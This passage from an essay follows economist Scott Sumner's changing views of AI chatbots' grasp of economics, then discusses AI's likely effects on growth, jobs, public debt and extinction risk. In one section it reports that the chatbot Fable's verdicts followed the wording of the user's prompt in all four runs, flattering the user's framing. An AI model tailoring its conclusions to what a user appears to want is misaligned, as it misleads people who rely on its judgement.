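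GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written. Its lowest score, 3 out of 10, was on Caplan's question about what happens to mechanics' wages if the government starts licensing mechanics and their work gets no better. Licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and demand doesn't fall, so wages must rise, but GPT-4 said this was not guaranteed. These results fit Sumner's distinction between memory and understanding, though two recall questions and one bad answer are a small sample.

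Landsburg gave the same model zero on one of his own questions in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. When a town's grocery stores merged into a monopoly, GPT-4 kept the price at $2 a pound, although the profit-maximising price was $47.50, and concluded that it lacked the information to say how many families would leave. A cautious "it depends" is a good answer to the oil question but was a mistake on the other two, so a model could pass Sumner's favourite question by hedging. The readers' transcripts are stronger evidence than the verdict alone because o1 also worked out correctly what would happen in each case.

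### Sumner changes his mind

Sumner is the leading expert on his own theory of the 2008 recession, so his questions about it allow a rough comparison of chatbots over time. In August 2024, he asked ChatTMI, a chatbot on his blog, to explain why he blames the Fed for the recession. One of its four points wrongly said that he considered money too tight in the early 2000s. He rated the rest at about the level of a very good undergraduate or a beginning graduate student. When he asked why most economists disagree with him, he called five of its six points pretty good. He said his jaw would have dropped had he seen the exchange three years earlier. But that December, he thought AIs were "a long way" from being able to explain his position to another economist.

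By July 2026 Sumner had changed his mind. Urba had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable whether market monetarist policies would have eased the recession more than those suggested by HANK models, in which many households have little savings and government payments matter more. In *The empire strikes back* (2026), Sumner said the answer was better than most economists would give. He also published his objections to parts of it, which Urba passed on to Fable.

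One objection was that Fable had treated a well-known study of government spending in American states as if it settled whether such spending helps the whole country. States that receive more federal money may grow faster than others, but the Fed may respond to the spending by tightening money, which would cancel the effect nationally. Fable withdrew the point and called the mistake the most common one in the profession. That supports Sumner's old idea of the chatbot as a mirror. It also resembles the coaching he had dismissed in 2024, since Fable corrected the error only after an expert objected.

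Sumner also accepted some of Fable's points. In *Fable responds*, he conceded that interest rates had fallen to zero very quickly in 2020, which strongly suggested that his preferred policy might not always prevent this. He called the reply "the deepest thinking on the subject that I've yet encountered (including humans.)" Later that month, he asked for the best argument against his account of 2008. Fable pointed out that he sometimes blames central banks for pursuing the wrong goal and sometimes for using their tools too timidly, and that in the second case government stimulus can work. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner doubted that late 2008 was a good example but agreed that he should be more open about what this implied.

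Sumner warned repeatedly that chatbots flatter their users, and Urba's experiments support this. Fable narrowly agreed when asked to assess the claim that market monetarism would have done better, but it also gave qualified support to the opposite claim when asked to assess that. According to a later Fable letter, which Sumner reprinted in *Not just a cheap date* (2026), the verdict followed the wording of the prompt in all four such runs. Two further runs, which asked Fable to judge between the earlier answers, produced conflicting results. The evidence and the main point of dispute stayed the same throughout, so the arguments deserve more weight than the verdicts. Flattery might also explain some of Sumner's enthusiasm, but it can't easily explain why he made concessions about his own theory.

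Fable had also proposed a test of understanding, in which it would predict Sumner's objections before he wrote them. By its own scoring, two of its seven predictions were partly right and one was wrong. The other four dealt with a document that Sumner chose not to answer.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, based a similarly high opinion of AI on ordinary work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (November 2026), he estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He thought AI could do 95% of his own work as a junior staffer in the 1990s, such as short analyses, memos and draft reports. It could not replace him as chair, because that job was mostly meetings, speeches and briefing the president.

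Furman also built a system called Paperwright, which takes a short prompt and spends two to ten hours producing an economics paper. He says that with almost no human input, AI writes decent papers and very good briefings. These are one economist's judgements, and many of his friends and former colleagues disliked his remarks about replacing the council's staff. But his judgements cover whole pieces of professional work, which Sumner never tested in his early prompts.

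## Growth, jobs and the danger of extinction

In *July 2026 links*, Sumner predicted, "We will not see double-digit growth in real GDP." He attached no date or probability to the prediction. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years and is about a fifth larger after ten. At 10%, the lowest rate that would prove him wrong, it doubles about every seven years. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and is almost 14 times as large after ten.

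### Why fast AI might mean slow growth

Sumner thinks people overestimate what any technology will do to growth and jobs because the economy is bigger and more varied than they realise. Productivity can surge in software while much of the economy moves "at a snail's pace".

Suppose AI transforms a fifth of the economy and the rest keeps growing at 2%. For total growth to reach 10%, the transformed fifth has to grow by 42% a year. It also has to keep its share of spending, which is difficult when its prices are collapsing. If that share fell to a tenth, total growth would be only 6%.

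The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about tasks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because other parts of the work, which Jones calls "weak links", have not sped up.

In a simple version, a product takes ten hours of work and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. Output per worker rises tenfold, but however fast the AI becomes, output can't rise further until AI can do the last hour too. By the same arithmetic, ten years of 30% growth would require AI to take over about 93% of all work, and ten years of 10% growth would require about 61%. These figures assume that growth has no other source and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

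The blog Conversable Economist (2026) cites Jones to support the view that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. But Jones also thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will eventually accelerate growth. If machines could do every mental and physical task, there would be no weak links left. Jones's argument is therefore mainly about delay, whereas Sumner's prediction has no time limit. Two months earlier, Sumner had relayed, without objection, Halperin's view that growth might accelerate far more than in the late 1990s, perhaps in 20 years. That view is compatible with Sumner's prediction only if he was thinking of the next decade or two.

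The historical record partly supports him. Sumner wrote in his December 2024 Econlib post about o1 that technology had been advancing for more than 100 years without productivity growth accelerating, though he was explaining why inflation had not become harder to forecast, not making a prediction about AI. Jones starts from much the same fact, that American growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and perhaps each only kept growth from slowing. Halperin points out that economic history also contains rapid accelerations. The Industrial Revolution was one, and a record that begins after it can't show how rare such events are.

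### The recent rise in productivity

American output per hour grew by around 2.5% a year from the end of 2022 to the start of 2026, a percentage point faster than before the pandemic. Some economists credit AI. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that output in the information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown thought earlier job cuts probably reflected overhiring during the pandemic, but the cuts had continued through the boom. He concluded that AI was making "a large contribution" to productivity growth. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was more cautious that month in *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026), where she called the effect uncertain and said that transformations take time.

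Sumner sided with the doubters. He quoted a column on the economics site VoxEU that attributed much of the acceleration to companies using their existing workers and equipment more intensively. According to the column, AI may have encouraged this by strengthening demand, but not by making production more efficient.

He also gave the example of hotels, many of which stopped cleaning rooms every day around the time of Covid. Their measured productivity rose because they needed less labour per guest. The hotels were providing less service, which is a slightly different problem from the column's, where staff were worked harder. The hotel example applies directly to AI. Sumner complained that computers now answer customer phone lines less effectively than people did, and this would also count as a productivity gain if the statistics missed the drop in quality.

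Even if AI caused the whole extra percentage point, output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. That would be a large improvement, but far short of double-digit growth. But the recent figures are a poor guide to later growth, because Jones's weak links would make AI's effect small at first. In the ten-hour example, automating the first hour raises output by 11%, while automating the ninth doubles it. Both Sumner and someone expecting explosive growth in the 2030s should therefore predict modest growth today.

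Sumner wrote in the same July post that AI might make the world change faster in the next 11 years than it did in the last 11.

### Can AI pay off the public debt?

Sumner once thought that AI might solve the government debt problem, since faster growth brings in more tax revenue. In May 2026, he relayed Halperin's objection that faster growth also raises interest rates. The American government must refinance its debt roughly every six years, so it would soon be paying the higher rates.

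The effect on government debt depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. Suppose debt equals a year's GDP and taxes cover all spending except interest. With interest at 3% and growth at 2%, debt as a share of GDP rises by about one percentage point a year. If AI adds three points to both rates, the share still rises by about one point a year. The government gains only until its old, lower-interest debt comes due. If a sixth of that debt came due each year, the gain would total about ten points of GDP.

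Halperin told Beckworth that interest rates rise roughly one for one with growth. That is at the top of the range in his paper with Chow and Mazlish, where the average estimate was a rise of 0.53 points for each point of growth. At that average, three extra points of growth would raise the interest rate to only 4.6%, and debt would fall by 0.4 points of GDP a year. Sumner's old view would then be partly right. The case for it would be stronger in Maresca's model, where growth rises sharply while the safe interest rate falls. Sumner's change of mind about debt therefore depends on rejecting models in which AI lowers rates.

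Halperin's objection also leaves out Congress's choice about how fast spending grows. If tax revenue grew with the economy and Congress let spending grow more slowly, the debt would shrink even if the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate stayed the same.

### Layoffs and total spending

Sumner is optimistic about jobs. He writes that settlers who went west to farm in the 1890s could not have imagined that their great-grandchildren would be pet psychologists, high-speed traders or wedding planners, and he expects a vast number of equally unimaginable jobs in 50 years.

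The comparison works only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new jobs. Tractors replaced farm workers but could not do newer jobs such as wedding planning, whereas a sufficiently general AI might take new jobs as fast as they appeared. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) says most economists share optimism like Sumner's because two centuries of automation raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment. Barnett argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could break this pattern and leave wages too low to live on.

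Sumner blames most American recessions, not just the one in 2008, on drops in total spending. Suppose employers have $5 million to spend on wages and employ 100 people at $50,000 each. If total spending drops by 5% and wages don't change, they can afford only 95 workers. He said in his Conversations with Tyler interview that he didn't think shocks to particular industries were crucial.

He has not worked out what this implies for AI layoffs, but one can draw an inference. Suppose a bank replaces 1,000 clerks with software. The money it saves goes to its shareholders, its customers or its suppliers. As long as the central bank keeps total spending growing steadily, sales must rise somewhere else, and employers there can hire. The clerks might still spend months looking for work. But if the central bank let total spending fall, layoffs would spread to companies that AI had not affected.

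The passages Sumner quotes from Halperin fit this inference. If AI raises the interest rate that the economy needs, a central bank will cause inflation by keeping rates too low and "excess unemployment" by setting them too high. Halperin thinks monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse but can't solve the underlying problem of redistribution, which is a job for taxes and public spending.

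Halperin also explains why a spending target might suit an AI boom. If one company becomes more productive, it cuts its price and sells more, while other companies leave their prices alone. Output rises, the average price falls and total spending stays the same. A central bank targeting inflation would have to push up other companies' prices to compensate. With a 4.5% target for spending growth, a rise in real growth from 2.5% to 5% would cut inflation from 2% to about −0.5%, and people would receive AI's benefits as lower prices.

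MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* relays a Bloomberg report on a speech by Cook, a Fed governor, who warned that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without any shortage of demand. The Fed, she said, might then be unable to reduce it without raising inflation. Sumner's rule would also have the Fed hold back, since a central bank with a spending target doesn't ease just because unemployment has risen.

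A model by the economists Fornaro and Wolf is closer to Sumner's usual diagnosis. In their model, AI can cause a slump because it hurts workers, who spend most of what they earn. Monetary expansion can turn the slump into a boom, but AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment, and weak demand may push interest rates down to the zero bound. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes. In both this model and Maresca's, the distribution of income determines whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. Halperin's warning about keeping rates too low would apply only if AI raises them.

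Sumner has been skeptical of claims that AI is already hurting employment. In *A Serious Look at Interest Rates*, an August 2025 Econlib post, he found one such argument from Twitter unpersuasive, though he said someone could probably make a better one. In July 2026, he noted that weekly payrolls, a measure of employers' total pay, had been well behaved for two years. He still considered monetary policy slightly too loose, so by his own gauge AI had not caused a shortage of spending.

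Sumner treats payrolls as roughly equivalent to what he calls "core" nominal GDP, but AI could make the two grow at different rates. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 spent, and the central bank hits its target of 4.5% growth in spending every year for ten years. Spending rises to $155. If AI has cut the workers' share to 30%, they receive $47, about a fifth less than before. After adjusting for prices, they are worse off as a group unless total output has at least doubled, which takes output growth of about 7% a year over the decade.

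The central bank could try to keep payrolls growing at 4.5% instead. Total spending would then have to grow 12% a year, tripling in ten years. With real growth of 3%, inflation would be about 9%. These figures quantify Cook's warning and show why steady spending cannot by itself protect wages.

Sumner's forecasts of modest growth and plentiful jobs support each other. Weak links would hold back growth because the economy would still need people for some tasks, and employers would have to pay them. If AI can do nearly everything, wages are in more danger, but growth could also be much faster than Sumner expects.

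### How worried is Sumner about extinction?

Sumner commented most directly on the danger of extinction on 6 February 2023. Under his first Econlib post about ChatGPT, he told Arnold Kling that the chatbot's mistakes reassured him that we were "a considerable period away from any sort of existential alignment crisis". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and a failure would be existential if it threatened humanity's survival. Sumner was commenting on timing and did not deny the danger.

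The o1 model answered the oil question correctly 22 months later, and by July 2026 Sumner admired Fable's thinking about monetary policy. Any reassurance he drew from ChatGPT's errors should have disappeared once models stopped making them. The improvement does not mean that a crisis is close, because being good at economics is different from having dangerous goals. The errors were also weak evidence of safety in 2023, since a model could fail at supply and demand and still be good at hacking.

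Sumner seems to have written little about extinction risk. Econlib lists hundreds of his posts from mid-2021 to August 2025, and only five have "AI" in the title. None of those five titles mentions extinction, a pause in development or regulation, and the closest is *AI control and monetary policy* (August 2023). Titles are an imperfect guide, though, because his 2023 comment appeared under a post about supply and demand.

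In the comments on *The artificial macroeconomist*, a reader doubted that language models could lead to superintelligence. Sumner was sceptical too, but he thought it reasonable to consider the possibility because AI researchers know far more about the subject than he does. This concession is unusual for him, since he generally trusts markets over experts. If he defers to AI researchers about what is possible, he also has some reason to listen to their warnings of danger.

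Sumner no longer sounded reassured in his July 2026 post. He doubted that philosophers or theologians could make AI ethical. He believes that people became more ethical through novels and other narrative arts, and that AI systems would have to learn the same way. He wrote that this might fail because they lack the emotions that help people absorb a novel's moral lessons, but that "it's probably our only hope". He may have meant the only hope of making AI ethical, not of human survival.

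The same post opens with Cowen's more cheerful comparison of AI systems to pets, which Sumner quoted without comment. Cowen made an exception for "Wall Street AIs", since nobody really teaches them to cooperate. That exception complicates Sumner's position in *The artificial macroeconomist*, where he wrote that he would still want markets to guide monetary policy in a world with superintelligence, because prices would incorporate its views. The systems that Cowen considers most worrying could be setting the prices that Sumner wants central banks to follow.

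Sumner's growth forecast gives little reassurance about extinction. Weak links slow growth because the whole economy has to improve, including hotels and building sites. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would not need to improve any of these. The attacker would also face weak links, such as getting materials and a laboratory, but far fewer than would hold back 30% annual growth.
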